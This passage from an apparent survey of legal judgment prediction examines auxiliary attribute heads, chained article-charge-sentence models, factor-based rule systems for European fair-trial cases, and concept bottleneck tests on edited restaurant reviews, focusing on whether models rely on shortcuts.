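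On the smallest dataset, the model that also predicts legal attributes reached a macro-F1 of 64.9 over all 149 charges, compared with 57.0 for an LSTM of comparable size. Accuracy rose only from 92.7% to 93.4%. Most of the macro-F1 gain came from rare charges. F1 rose from 32.6 to 49.7 for the 49 charges with at most ten cases, from 55.0 to 60.0 for the 51 charges of medium frequency, and from 83.3 to 85.2 for the 49 most common. The test set is about an eighth the size of the training set, so the figure for rare charges is probably based on about 60 cases or fewer. However, macro-F1 also rose on the two larger datasets.

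Hu and colleagues then removed parts of the design. These are the macro-F1 scores:

| Version | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, charge only | 57.3 | 62.6 | 66.8 |
| Attribute heads added, but charge layer receives only *e* | 57.2 | 62.5 | 65.4 |
| Charge layer receives attribute vectors made without attention | 60.0 | 60.9 | 58.6 |
| Full model | 64.9 | 67.1 | 73.1 |

The second row shows the plain auxiliary head, which did no better than training on charges alone. Training the encoder to predict violence and intent improved charge prediction only after the researchers connected the two. Even then, the improvement may not come from the attribute labels, because the full model also has ten extra ways of averaging the words, and the comparison lacks a version that keeps these but drops the attribute loss.

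None of these scores measures what the charge decision relied on, and Hu and colleagues didn't test it. They describe one case of intentional injury that the LSTM mistook for affray, while their model correctly predicted both physical injury and the charge. They also show a heat map of the attention weights. A direct test would use edited pairs to check whether deleting the attack from the dormitory case changes the charge from robbery to theft, and whether changing the stolen goods leaves the charge the same.

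Automated edits are a poor substitute because they can remove words the prediction should depend on. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge is Power*, masked single words in human rights cases and contract clauses and counted how often the prediction changed. A BERT trained on legal texts changed its prediction in 11.27% of the contract tests, but they note that some of the masked words were ones that identify the type of clause.

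### Chaining article, charge and sentence

A Chinese judge first identifies the relevant article of the criminal code, then decides the charge, and then the sentence. *Legal Judgment Prediction via Topological Learning* (Zhong, Guo and colleagues, 2018) builds this order into a network called TopJudge. Each of the three tasks has its own recurrent unit. The charge unit starts from the internal state of the article unit, and the sentence unit starts from the states of both. All three units also receive a vector that encodes the facts of the case.

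*Dependency Learning for Legal Judgment Prediction with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2021) uses T5, a pre-trained text-generation model, to make a similar chain of predictions. The model generates the law article, the charge and the sentence in that order, so each answer can depend on those before it. In the table, "shared encoder" means one encoder with a separate output layer for each task and no links between the tasks. The figures are macro-F1 for the charge.

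| Experiment | Charge only | Shared encoder | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, 1,007,744 cases | 33.7 | 42.5 | 49.1 |
| Zhong and colleagues, 175,744 cases | 51.1 | 61.7 | 70.9 |
| Zhong and colleagues, 113,536 cases | 67.2 | 71.6 | 78.3 |
| Huang and colleagues, T5, 10,000 training cases | 49.9 | 45.5 | 51.2 |

Chaining helped every time, though it beat the charge-only T5 by little more than a point. The results for a shared encoder conflict, and it's not clear why. A shared encoder brought large gains in the 2018 experiments, but with T5 it did worse than training on the charge alone, and Huang and colleagues found no significant benefit on most tasks for any of the five networks they tried.

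The link from article to charge accounted for most of the benefit of linking tasks in TopJudge. When Zhong and colleagues removed it on the middle dataset, F1 for the charge fell from 70.9 to 60.2, about the same as with no links. One of their examples shows the kind of error the link prevents. In a case of affray, the network with a shared encoder correctly predicted article 293, which covers affray, but its separate output layer for charges, using the same vector, predicted intentional damage to property.

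Huang and colleagues also found that the legal order wasn't always best. T5 did better when it generated the prison term before the charge, because a wrong charge would otherwise distort its prediction of the term. In one case, a defendant had thrown burning alcohol at someone's face. The model predicted article 114, arson and 36 months in prison. When the researchers replaced the article with the correct one, the predicted charge changed to intentional injury and the prison term to six months, close to the actual eight.

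This replacement is an intervention, so it shows that the charge depended on the article in that case. But the model also predicts the article from the text. If it had chosen the arson article because of the word "burning", that mistake would have carried through to the charge. Neither project tested which facts the predictions relied on.

Both chains also learned from facts that a judge had written up after the trial, with hindsight. *Legal Judgment Prediction with Multi-Stage Case Representation Learning* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) avoided this in civil cases by using the parties' claims and a transcript of the court debate as input. It used the facts that the judge accepted as auxiliary labels, which, unlike Hu's attributes, varied from case to case. The network multiplies each fact's vector by the predicted probability of that fact before using the vector to decide the claims. It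 reached a micro-F1 (calculated over all claims together) of 86.5, almost the same as the 86.6 achieved with the judge's summary as input.

### The field in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still train networks to predict article, charge and sentence together. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) describes a system from 2024 in which each prediction narrows the candidates for the next, and one from 2025 that adds written definitions of the labels. Others give the whole task to a large language model. *GLARE* (2025) lets the model look up legal sources as it reasons about articles and charges, and *LegalGraphRAG* (2026) uses a group of agents to predict the charge, article and sentence. In *ChJGBench* (2026), the model writes an entire judgment, from which the benchmark extracts the charge. The data have also become more realistic. *MultiJustice* (2025) covers cases with several defendants or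 charges, which Hu, Zhong and their colleagues had left out.

*JUREX-4E* (2025) is the closest successor to the attribute table. For each charge, legal experts described the four elements that Chinese criminal law requires: the offender, the state of mind, the conduct and the interest harmed. These descriptions go into the model's prompt, so the method doesn't require training an auxiliary head. However, newer models still confuse charges that the 2018 networks confused. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling LLMs for Legal Reasoning* (2025) lists confusion between fraud and contract fraud among the errors of 2025 reasoning models.

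Researchers have also begun to test what evidence models rely on. *J&H* (2025) inserts the elements of a similar crime into a case description and checks whether a language model changes its answer. In one example, the defendant's previous crimes influenced the model's choice of charge.

Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, tested a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to predict, in order, whether the act fits the definition of a crime, whether something such as self-defence justifies it, and whether the defendant is personally responsible. Published cases nearly always end in conviction, so those researchers had created examples of innocent defendants by rewriting guilty cases. The model did well on similar data, but on 3,412 real acquittals from South Korea, it predicted guilty verdicts for 82.93% of the defendants.

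Jeong and Lee conclude that the model had learned artificial signs of innocence from the rewritten cases. This is probably part of the explanation, because the model also predicted guilty verdicts for 47.60% of the innocent defendants in a second set of rewritten Chinese cases. But the Korean cases also come from a different country and legal system, so the 82.93% can't be attributed to the missing signs alone.

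Their remedy gives one language model two sets of instructions, one for a judge and one for a defence lawyer who challenges the judge's answer at each of the three steps. This lowered the figure to 16.69%, though a system that acquits everyone would score 0% on this test. On data with both outcomes, adding the defence lawyer cut wrongful convictions from 53.21% to 10.71% but raised wrongful acquittals from 3.93% to 33.93%. As Jeong and Lee say, the lawyer mostly shifts the threshold between guilty and not guilty.

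### A perfect auxiliary head that changes nothing

An auxiliary head can reach perfect accuracy while the decision still rests entirely on a shortcut, as a small example shows. Let the correct charge *y* be +1 for robbery and −1 for theft. Let *c* be a true attribute, +1 if the defendant used violence and −1 if not. Let *s* be a shortcut, such as the police district named in the file, +1 for one district and −1 for another. Suppose every robbery in the training data comes from the first district and every theft from the second. Then *s* = *c* = *y* in every training case.

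Suppose the encoder's vector holds both *s* and *c*, and the two output layers each read one of them, with the same positive weight *w*:

charge score = *w* × *s*

attribute score = *w* × *c*

A positive score means robbery, or violence. The cross-entropy loss for each layer is log(1 + e^(−*w*)), so the total is:

total loss = (1 + λ) × log(1 + e^(−*w*))

This falls towards zero, the lowest possible value, as *w* grows. If the charge layer uses *c* instead of *s*, the loss is the same for every *w* and every λ, because the two are equal in every training case. Increasing the weight on the auxiliary task therefore can't favour the network that uses violence over the one that uses the police district.

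When a robbery comes from the theft district (*s* = −1, *c* = +1), the attribute layer correctly predicts violence, but the charge layer predicts theft. On a test set containing only such cases, the network scores 100% on the attribute and 0% on the charge.

This proves that the bad solution is possible, though training may not find it. It does rule out the common inference that a network which predicts the legal attributes correctly must be using them. In the affray case above, a real network predicted the correct article but the wrong charge, which is a less extreme example of the same problem. Ensuring that the network uses the predicted labels requires computing the decision from them, as a concept bottleneck does.

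### When supervision can shift the decision

In practice a charge layer can read both features, and how much it uses each depends on how strongly the vector expresses them. Let the encoder output *s* at scale *k*ₛ and *c* at scale *k*꜀, and give the charge layer a weight for each:

charge score = *a* × *k*ₛ × *s* + *b* × *k*꜀ × *c*

Require a score of +1 for every robbery and −1 for every theft in training, which means *a* × *k*ₛ + *b* × *k*꜀ = 1. Many pairs of weights satisfy this. The smallest pair, measured by *a*² + *b*², is:

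*a* = *k*ₛ / (*k*ₛ² + *k*꜀²) and *b* = *k*꜀ / (*k*ₛ² + *k*꜀²)

Multiplying each weight by its scale gives each feature's share of the decision:

share of *s* = *k*ₛ² / (*k*ₛ² + *k*꜀²) and share of *c* = *k*꜀² / (*k*ₛ² + *k*꜀²)

Small weights are a reasonable assumption. If the encoder stays fixed and both weights start at zero, each step of gradient descent changes them in proportion to *k*ₛ and *k*꜀, so the shares are the same.

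With equal scales, *s* and *c* each contribute half. If attribute supervision doubles the scale of *c*, the weights become *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.4, so *s* contributes 0.2 and *c* contributes 0.8. The last column below gives the score for a robbery with the shortcut reversed, and a score above zero is correct.

| Scale of *s* | Scale of *c* | Share of *s* | Share of *c* | Score with *s* reversed |
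|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 | −0.38 |

In the second row, the decision stays correct when the shortcut is reversed, although the shortcut still lowers the score from 1 to 0.6. In the last row, the same supervision triples the share of the true attribute, but the network still gets every reversed case wrong. To get these cases right, the attribute has to become stronger than the shortcut, and cues such as a fixed phrase or a paragraph number start out very strong. Because accuracy on reversed cases can stay at zero while reliance on the shortcut falls, testing only on counter-examples would miss the improvement.

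The doubling is itself an assumption. In this example the police district predicts the attribute label as well as it predicts the charge, so the attribute head could also learn to rely on the district, and supervision would then strengthen the shortcut. The head can learn to favour violence over the district only if the training data include violent cases from other districts or non-violent cases from this one.

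The attribute table supplies some of these cases if the data include other crimes. Intentional injury also counts as violent, and if those cases come from many districts, the district no longer predicts violence. The network of Hu and colleagues may have improved on rare charges this way, by learning from common crimes how texts describe violence. The table does not protect against a cue that accompanies the attribute across all charges, such as a phrase that prosecutors use in every violent case.

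### Robustness and new spurious links

Experiments on sentence pairs support the idea that an extra task helps only if the data include exceptions to the shortcut. Tu and colleagues trained BERT to recognise whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Pairs with exactly the same words nearly always do, so a model can use word overlap as a shortcut. On PAWS, where many such pairs differ in meaning, BERT scored 36.1%. Training it on three other collections of sentence pairs at the same time raised this to 45.9%.

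The researchers then deleted 228 of the roughly 364,000 Quora pairs, choosing pairs whose two questions used the same words but had different meanings. The score with multi-task training dropped to 38.2%, losing nearly four fifths of the gain. Deleting 228 pairs at random left it at 44.3%. Deleting 727 counter-examples from one of the auxiliary datasets also did little harm. So the extra tasks had mainly helped BERT learn from the few exceptions in its own task, and could not replace those exceptions.

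The benefit also depended on the model. On HANS, multi-task training raised BERT's accuracy from 62.5% to 68.2%, but RoBERTa's went from 74.1% to 72.8%, a difference within the noise. Tu and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa could learn enough from the exceptions without multi-task training. Their auxiliary tasks used other texts, whereas legal attributes describe the same text as the charge, so the results apply only partly to charge prediction.

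Extra tasks can also do harm. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (*Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, 2022), a different group from the one behind the attribute table, studied pairs of tasks that depend on separate features but whose labels tend to agree in the training data. A shared encoder has to represent both features, so each task's output layer can also use the other task's feature. They proved for a simple linear case that unless the labels agree exactly half the time, even the best classifier for one task gives some weight to the other task's feature. This helps prediction only while the relationship between the labels stays the same.

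They measured the effect as the share of each model's sensitivity to its input that came from irrelevant features. On simulated data, this share rose from 12.8% for separate models to 24.6% for a shared one, and accuracy on data with a changed link fell from 90.6% to 88.2%. On images of two handwritten digits side by side, the share rose from 26.1% to 32.8% and accuracy fell from 87.4% to 84.6%. The shared model had slightly higher training accuracy in both experiments, so training accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

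Legal attributes carry the same risk, because an attribute that matters for one charge may be irrelevant to another. An encoder must express "public place" clearly for the crimes that depend on it. If most injuries in the training data happened at home, the charge layer can then treat a public place as evidence against intentional injury, even though it is legally irrelevant to that charge. By the same formula for the shares, doubling the scale of an irrelevant feature that was as strong as the relevant one cuts the relevant one's share from 0.5 to 0.2.

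## Fair-trial cases: predicting legal factors first and deriving the outcome by rule

A network with an auxiliary head can predict the legal facts and still not use them in its final layer. A two-stage system prevents this. A trained model reads the facts of a case and assigns legal factors to it, and explicit rules written by people who know the law then derive the outcome from those factors. The system is effectively a concept bottleneck with an untrained last step. In *Reasoning with Legal Cases*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2022) explain that the design is appealing because the outcome follows once a model has assigned the factors. A letterhead can still affect the outcome, but only by changing which factors the model assigns.

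### Trade secrets: strong rules and weak factors

Researchers first tried the design on American trade-secret disputes. CATO, a program from the 1990s that taught law students to argue from past cases, describes these disputes with 26 factors. For example, a nondisclosure agreement signed by the defendant favours the plaintiff, while the defendant benefits if the plaintiff's firm had no security measures.

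Ashley and Brüninghaus (2009), in *Automatically classifying case texts and predicting outcomes*, joined two programs that use such factors. SMILE reads a description of the facts and assigns the factors. IBP (issue-based prediction) sorts the factors by legal issue, such as whether the parties had a confidential relationship, and predicts the winner using a database of past cases. *Annotated insights into legal reasoning*, a later paper about a fair-trial dataset, reports accuracy of over 90% when people assigned the factors and below 70% when SMILE did.

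Dividing the outcome into issues helped. Mumford and colleagues cite a 2003 test on 186 cases in which IBP scored 91.4% and left only one case unanswered. A similar program that treated the whole outcome as a single issue scored 68.3% and left 50 unanswered.

The scores for hand-assigned factors may still overstate how well the rules work. People usually assign factors to a decided case by reading the opinion, which the judge wrote already knowing who would win, and a factor is easier to spot when the judge relied on it. Hand-assigned factors also don't always determine the outcome. *JusticeBot* (2023) describes an earlier project on landlord-tenant disputes in which a model had difficulty predicting new cases even from factors that people had annotated.

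### Domain names: learning the link from factors to outcome

Writing rules for a new area of law requires scarce expertise. In *Scalable and explainable legal prediction*, Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues (2021) tried to learn the link from factors to outcome instead of writing rules for it. They used disputes over domain names, which World Intellectual Property Organization panels decide. To win, the complainant must establish that the name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith.

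Two annotators without legal training tagged the panel's findings in 25 decisions. One tag, for instance, marks a finding that the complainant owns the trademark. Software then copied each tag to sentences of similar meaning in more than 16,000 decisions, and a standard classifier learned to predict the outcome from the tags. The copying is error-prone because the software treats two sentences that differ only by the word "not" as nearly the same. The team tried to compensate by recording whether each tagged finding was positive or negative.

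The findings are also where a panel explains its decision. Branting and colleagues report that a classifier given only words and phrases from the findings predicted the outcome with an MCC of 81.5. Tags from the same sentences should therefore predict the outcome well even if they don't capture the right evidence. A new dispute has no findings yet, so a useful system must recognise the same factors in the parties' arguments and the background facts. Domain-name disputes may be unusually easy in this respect, since panels describe them in fairly uniform terms, as *Annotated insights into legal reasoning* points out.

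Branting and colleagues also tested a different design with 61 people. In this design, a network predicts the outcome directly from the text and highlights the passages with the highest attention weights. The highlights did not measurably improve the speed or accuracy of people's decisions. Whether factor tags would have helped more is unknown.

### Article 6 as a set of rules

Article 6, the right to a fair trial, suits hand-written rules because it mostly concerns procedure. Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*, built a model of it, and Steging and colleagues generated their artificial fair-trial cases from a model of the same kind. The version in *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning* (Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023) has four levels: the outcome, 5 issues, 18 intermediate factors and 34 leaf factors,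 which are the closest to the facts. One path through it looks like this:

no violation = fair hearing AND public hearing AND reasonable time AND presumption of innocence AND minimum rights of the defence

reasonable time = balance of complexity and circumstances AND no unreasonable delays

no unreasonable delays = the applicant was responsible for the delays OR the delays were justified

Suppose a civil case took nine years, the applicant did nothing to slow it down, and the state had no good excuse. Both leaf factors in the last line are false, so "no unreasonable delays" is false, "reasonable time" is false, and the rules give a violation. A lawyer can follow and dispute each step.

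The same structure magnifies mistakes. Thirteen of the 18 intermediate factors require all their leaf factors to be satisfied, and these 13 have 23 leaf factors in total. Suppose that factors nobody has raised count as satisfied, and that a classifier for each of the 23 is right 98% of the time, with independent errors. In a case without a violation, all 23 will be right only 63% of the time (0.98²³), so the rules will wrongly find a violation in more than a third of these cases. In a case with a violation, an extra false alarm can't make the verdict wrong. Small errors in the factors therefore bias the system towards finding violations. The court's published judgments would partly hide this bias, because most of them find a violation.

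### Factor labels worked out from the verdict

Mumford and colleagues' 2022 experiment used 575 Article 6 cases in English from January 2015 to January 2022, of which 425 were violations. They avoided the most obvious giveaways in this court's documents by using only admissible cases and removing headings and paragraph numbers. A frozen RoBERTa model encoded each paragraph of the facts. For each of 32 factors, a separate BERT model then combined the paragraphs and predicted yes or no, and a short program applied the rules to these predictions. Because the rules take only yes or no as input, information cannot leak through the exact value of a prediction.

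Nobody had yet marked the factors in these cases, so the researchers worked backwards from the verdict. For each factor, a program considered every combination of factors that would lead to the correct verdict and calculated the share in which the factor was present. That share became the probability of treating the case as an example of the factor during training.

In a simplified version with only the five issues, there are 32 combinations of true and false. Only the combination with all five true gives "no violation", so each issue in a non-violation case is labelled with a probability of 1. The other 31 combinations give a violation, and each issue is true in 15 of them, so each issue in a violation case is labelled with a probability of about 0.48. A violation involving a nine-year delay therefore gets the same five labels as one involving a missing interpreter.

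The labels therefore gave the factor classifiers no information about a case except its verdict. The table of legal attributes that Hu and colleagues used for criminal charges had a similar weakness, but it distinguished 149 charges rather than two verdicts. Nothing in the labels specifically trained the interpreter classifier to detect evidence about interpreters, yet the rules would still treat its output as a finding about an interpreter.

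The hybrid system predicted the verdict with an accuracy of 72.00% and an MCC of 33.98, averaged over 20 runs. An end-to-end classifier with the same encoder scored 66.78% and 17.90. Always answering "violation" would be right in 73.9% of the 575 cases but have an MCC of zero, so the hybrid system is better than that baseline at telling the two classes apart, though slightly less accurate.

Mumford and colleagues report the gain over the end-to-end classifier as highly significant, but that classifier's accuracy varied oddly little between runs. Each run should have used a new random test set of 115 cases, so chance alone should have made the number of correct answers vary by four or five from one run to the next. Yet accuracy stayed between 66.08% and 66.95% in all 20 runs, a difference of one case. The classifier probably ran on the same test set each time, in which case its average is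 weak evidence of its accuracy on other test sets. If the gain is real, it can't come from knowledge of individual factors, because the labels contained none. Combining 32 models trained on differently randomised labels may have been enough to produce it.

### Factor labels from 27 law students

To get real labels, Mumford and colleagues hired 27 final-year law students for a week of evenings. Sixteen had taken a course on the convention. For each case, a student marked each issue and intermediate factor as relevant and satisfied, relevant and not satisfied, or not relevant. Anything left blank counted as not relevant. A pilot had shown that keeping 34 leaf factors in mind as well would be too slow. The students labeled 5 to 11 cases an hour and 695 in total.

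Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two people, was 0.551 for violations and 0.570 for non-violations. *Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights*, by Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, also reports that the students gave the same answer about 90% of the time. This figure is much higher than the kappas because most factors are irrelevant to most cases, so students would often agree by chance. Together, the two measures imply that chance agreement was about 76%. The students were moderately consistent, but their labels may still be wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no expert annotations to check them against.

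Mumford and colleagues trained a separate classifier for every issue and factor on 673 of these cases, a small number for 57 tasks. They repeated each task with 20 random splits into 80% training and 20% test data. The table gives averages for each level. The F1 score is for cases in which the issue or factor is relevant.

| Level | Accuracy | Accuracy of always choosing the majority class | F1 | MCC |
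|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 issues | 81.03 | 78.94 | 54.97 | 34.15 |
| 18 intermediate factors | 88.21 | 89.04 | 36.56 | 30.01 |
| 34 leaf factors | 88.19 | 90.04 | 38.18 | 32.09 |

At the lower two levels, always choosing the majority class is slightly more accurate than using the trained classifiers, because a typical factor is relevant in only about a tenth of cases. The MCC scores show that the classifiers had learned something, but they varied across factors, from 0 to about 66 for intermediate factors and from 0 to about 70 for leaf factors. The researchers attribute this variation mainly to how often each factor occurs, with the lowest scores on rare factors.

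The researchers found the leaf-level result especially encouraging because no student had labelled those factors, and a program had inferred the labels from the level above. For example, if three of five students marked "access to court" as satisfied, one marked it as not satisfied and one left it blank, the program gave each of its two leaf factors, "opportunity for tribunal" and "legitimate reasons for limitations", a 60% chance of counting as relevant and a separate 20% chance of counting as irrelevant.

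Leaf factors under the same intermediate factor always get the same probabilities. No classifier could learn from such labels to tell them apart, so the leaf-level score mostly measures the intermediate level again. The leaf-level score may be two points higher because an intermediate factor with three leaf factors counts three times in the average.

### Relevant or satisfied

The rules can't use these predictions. Applying the rules requires knowing whether the trial took a reasonable time, but the 2023 classifiers predict only whether its length was at issue, because Mumford and colleagues had merged "satisfied" and "not satisfied" into a single label. Even getting every such label right would not determine the verdict, since the court may examine a complaint about delay and reject it.

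In 2022 the system derived verdicts from factors that nobody had labelled, and in 2023 it learned from labelled factors but did not derive verdicts. Neither experiment therefore measures how well a system would predict verdicts if it learned from the students' factors and then applied the rules.

Predicting relevance is also the easier task. A long list of hearing dates suggests a complaint about delay, much as the topic of a case suggests which article the applicant invoked. Deciding whether the delay was justified requires weighing the complexity of the case, how both sides behaved and what was at stake. The published annotations record the two labels separately, so other researchers could train classifiers on the harder task.

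### Knowledge of the verdict in the labels

The separate labels would also pose a problem. The students read only "The Law", the section of each judgment in which the court gives its reasoning, because it matches the structure of the rules. The classifiers read only "The Facts". The students were therefore recording what the court had said about whether a delay was reasonable, not judging it from the facts themselves.

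This is the sensible place to look for the court's reasons. But under the rules, any intermediate factor that is not satisfied leads to a violation. If the students applied the scheme consistently, "not satisfied" appears only in cases where the court found a violation. Among cases about delay, a classifier trained to separate "satisfied" from "not satisfied" would therefore be learning nearly the same distinction as the verdict, and any phrase in the facts that gives away the verdict would help it.

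Merging the labels removes most, but perhaps not all, of this information. A court that has found one violation may decide it need not examine the applicant's other complaints. A student would then leave those factors blank, even if the facts supported them, so "not relevant" would depend partly on the verdict.

The facts section may also contain hindsight. A human study suggests that the facts reveal little about the verdict to an ordinary reader. In *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task* (Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023), 41 final-year students read the facts of Article 6 cases and predicted the verdicts with 51.1% accuracy and an MCC of 9.1. Law students who had studied the convention did no better than the others. By contrast, the students who labelled factors from the court's reasoning agreed with one another fairly well.

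The 2022 system had an MCC of about 34 on a different sample of cases. It may have done better than the students because it learned from hundreds of verdicts, while they saw only eight practice cases with the answers. It may also have used traces of the verdict in the wording of the facts. Mumford and colleagues mention such clues as an unproven possibility for this task.

### A shortcut in each factor

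A factor classifier can rely on the wrong evidence even if its training labels are perfect. Suppose most complaints against one state concern slow courts. A classifier for "reasonable time" can score well by learning the state's name. When a new complaint against that state concerns a biased judge, the classifier marks delay as relevant. If it also predicts that the delay was unreasonable, the rules derive a violation and output a legally correct argument for it. The argument is plausible and accurately describes how the rules derived the outcome, but the decision rests on the state's name.

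Deriving the outcome by rule guarantees that the verdict depends on the predicted factors, but not that those predictions rest on the right evidence in the text. Each of the 34 leaf factors has its own classifier, which can learn its own shortcut from a few positive cases.

Mumford and colleagues recognise the problem. In an earlier paper, *Explaining Factor Ascription* (Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon), they argue that an explanation of a verdict must also cover how the system assigned the factors. In their 2023 paper, they cite work by Steging and colleagues as a warning that good scores don't guarantee a correct rationale, and they propose examining the classifiers' attention weights. This could reveal a gross error, such as a classifier for delay that attends mainly to the applicant's nationality. But attention weights may not show what a network relies on, and a classifier that attends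 to the right paragraph may still respond to the wrong words in it.

Edited pairs would be a better test, and the two-stage design suits them. An experimenter could change the length of the proceedings from two years to nine, adjust the dates to match, and check that the factors for delay change while the factor for interpreters stays the same. Changing only the name of the state should not change any factor. With an end-to-end classifier, the same edits show only whether the verdict changed. Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 paper includes such tests.

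### The case for auditing

Mumford and colleagues' main argument for the design is that people can audit it. They argue that a system that predicts a verdict directly from a description of the facts can't meet legal standards of explanation and justification, however well it scores. If a model instead assigns factors from a set of rules that lawyers have approved, an auditor can see the grounds for each verdict.

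The argument is strong when the system gets a factor wrong. An applicant who reads that the system found no delay can point to the nine years, correct the factor and have the rules derive the verdict again. Lawyers can also change a single rule when the law changes, without retraining anything. Neither is possible when the system outputs only a probability of violation.

An audit of the predicted factors is less useful when the classifier gets a factor right for the wrong reason. A classifier that predicts unreasonable delay from the name of the state produces the same audit record as one that uses the dates, until a case arises in which the name and the dates point to different answers. An auditor can catch the error in that case only by reading the facts and assigning the factor independently, which is the work the system was meant to save. Auditing a sample of cases is a reasonable compromise,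 especially if the sample includes cases that don't fit the usual pattern.

### Language models as annotators

Large language models can also assign factors. A developer can give the model each factor's definition and the facts of a case, without training it on labels derived from verdicts. In their paper on annotation, Mumford and colleagues cite research suggesting that GPT-4 may match competent human annotators of legal texts. *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors* (2024) addresses an earlier step, finding the factors for an area of law. However, a model trained on the published judgments could still have learned the verdicts, and putting a definition in the prompt doesn't ensure that the model applies it.

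Other researchers want to keep explicit rules in the system. *Executable explanation traces for legal LLM predictions via retrieval-augmented codification* (2026) describes explanations that link the facts of a case to legal conditions written as code. These links make it possible to distinguish a missing statute from a condition that is coded wrongly. The paper also draws attention to a limit on any two-stage system. Some verdicts depend on things the text doesn't contain, such as the strength of the evidence or a judge's discretion, so factors assigned from the text can't settle them.

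Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for CATO's 26 trade-secret factors inside three small language models. They had another model write nearly 7,000 short passages, each illustrating a factor, and trained simple classifiers to detect the factors from the three models' internal activity. For every factor, the best classifier ranked passages with the factor above passages without it at least 99.8% of the time.

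A classifier that only counts words and pairs of words did almost as well, so Zhang and Ashley say their result doesn't show whether a model has learned the factor or just the wording that expresses it. Three of their four sample passages about a company without security measures mention a shared drive with "no access controls". A model could recognise that phrase without having learned what counts as a security measure.

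They also searched for single features in the models' activity that mark each factor. In two of the three models, the best feature for "the information was available from public sources" was also the best for "the plaintiff disclosed the information in a public forum". These are different legal factors, because only the second is about what the plaintiff did. The shared feature probably marks public availability in general, so a system that relied on it could attribute somebody else's disclosure to the plaintiff.

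## Restaurant reviews: deciding through a layer of named concepts

In the fair-trial system, people wrote the rules that turn legal factors into a verdict. Most concept bottlenecks learn both the concepts and this last step from data, so only the layer of predicted concepts can keep an irrelevant cue from affecting the decision. Restaurant reviews are useful for testing how well that layer works, because one collection includes edited copies in which a single concept changes.

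Few researchers have studied these models on text. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) counted the datasets used in 123 papers on concept bottlenecks since 2020. Seventy-two used the same collection of bird photographs, and four used the restaurant reviews. Much of the evidence about leakage therefore comes from images.

### Edits that change one aspect

*CEBaB* (Abraham et al., 2022) started with 2,299 reviews from the booking website OpenTable. Crowd workers rewrote them, changing only one aspect of the meal each time (food, service, ambiance or noise), which brought the total to 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled each text as positive, negative or unknown on every aspect, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched what the editor intended.

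The researchers illustrate the design with a simplified pair (real reviews are longer):

| Version | Text | Food | Ambiance | Service | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter. | Positive | Positive | Negative | 4 |
| Food edited | Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter. | Negative | Positive | Negative | 2 |

The edit changes relevant evidence, so the decision should change too, and the human ratings show by how much. A model that bases its rating only on what the review says about the waiters would give both versions the same score.

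Abraham and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict star ratings. They trained it on 1,755 texts, with only one version of any review, so that it couldn't learn the effect of an edit by comparing versions. The table shows the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

| Aspect | People's ratings | BERT's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
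| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The two columns align well for food and noise, but BERT's ratings respond too strongly to service, by almost half a star. The researchers nonetheless consider the columns well aligned. Because good service and good food tend to go together, BERT may have learned to treat praise for the waiter as a sign of a good meal. However, the human averages cover the whole collection and BERT's probably cover only the test reviews, so part of the difference may come from comparing different pairs.

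Researchers can also use the same data to test methods that claim to explain a model. Abraham and colleagues used six of them, including a version of SHAP for concepts, to predict how BERT's output would change after each edit. Most did worse than a crude baseline, which finds another review with the desired aspect labels and takes the difference between BERT's outputs on the two reviews. To find out whether a rating depends on the food, it is better to edit what the review says about the food than to rely on these methods.

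### Three ways to train a bottleneck

*Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) adds bottlenecks to four language models and tests them on CEBaB. A small layer turns the encoder's vector into one number per aspect, and a final linear layer turns those numbers into a rating.

Let *g* be the part that predicts concepts from the text *x*, and *f* the final layer. The true concepts are *c* and the correct label is *y*. Developers can train the two parts in three ways:

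- **Independent:** *g* minimises loss(*g*(*x*), *c*), and *f* separately minimises loss(*f*(*c*), *y*).
- **Sequential:** *g* trains as before and then stays fixed, while *f* minimises loss(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*).
- **Joint:** both parts together minimise λ × loss(*g*(*x*), *c*) + loss(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*).

Independent training fits the final layer to true concepts only, but at test time the layer receives predicted ones, which contain errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) attributes the method's lower accuracy to this mismatch. Sequential training removes the mismatch. Joint training does too, and it also lets errors in the rating change the concept predictions.

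Developers also choose what the final layer receives. A soft bottleneck passes on the predicted probability, such as 0.90, while a hard bottleneck first rounds it to yes or no.

Tan and colleagues used joint training for their main results because it scored best on both ratings and concepts. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Encoder | Rating, no bottleneck | Rating, with bottleneck | Concepts |
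|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 71.36 | 70.98 | 96.12 |
| BERT | 68.75 | 67.27 | 93.65 |
| GPT-2 | 66.69 | 64.04 | 92.14 |
| LSTM | 40.57 | 56.47 | 86.46 |

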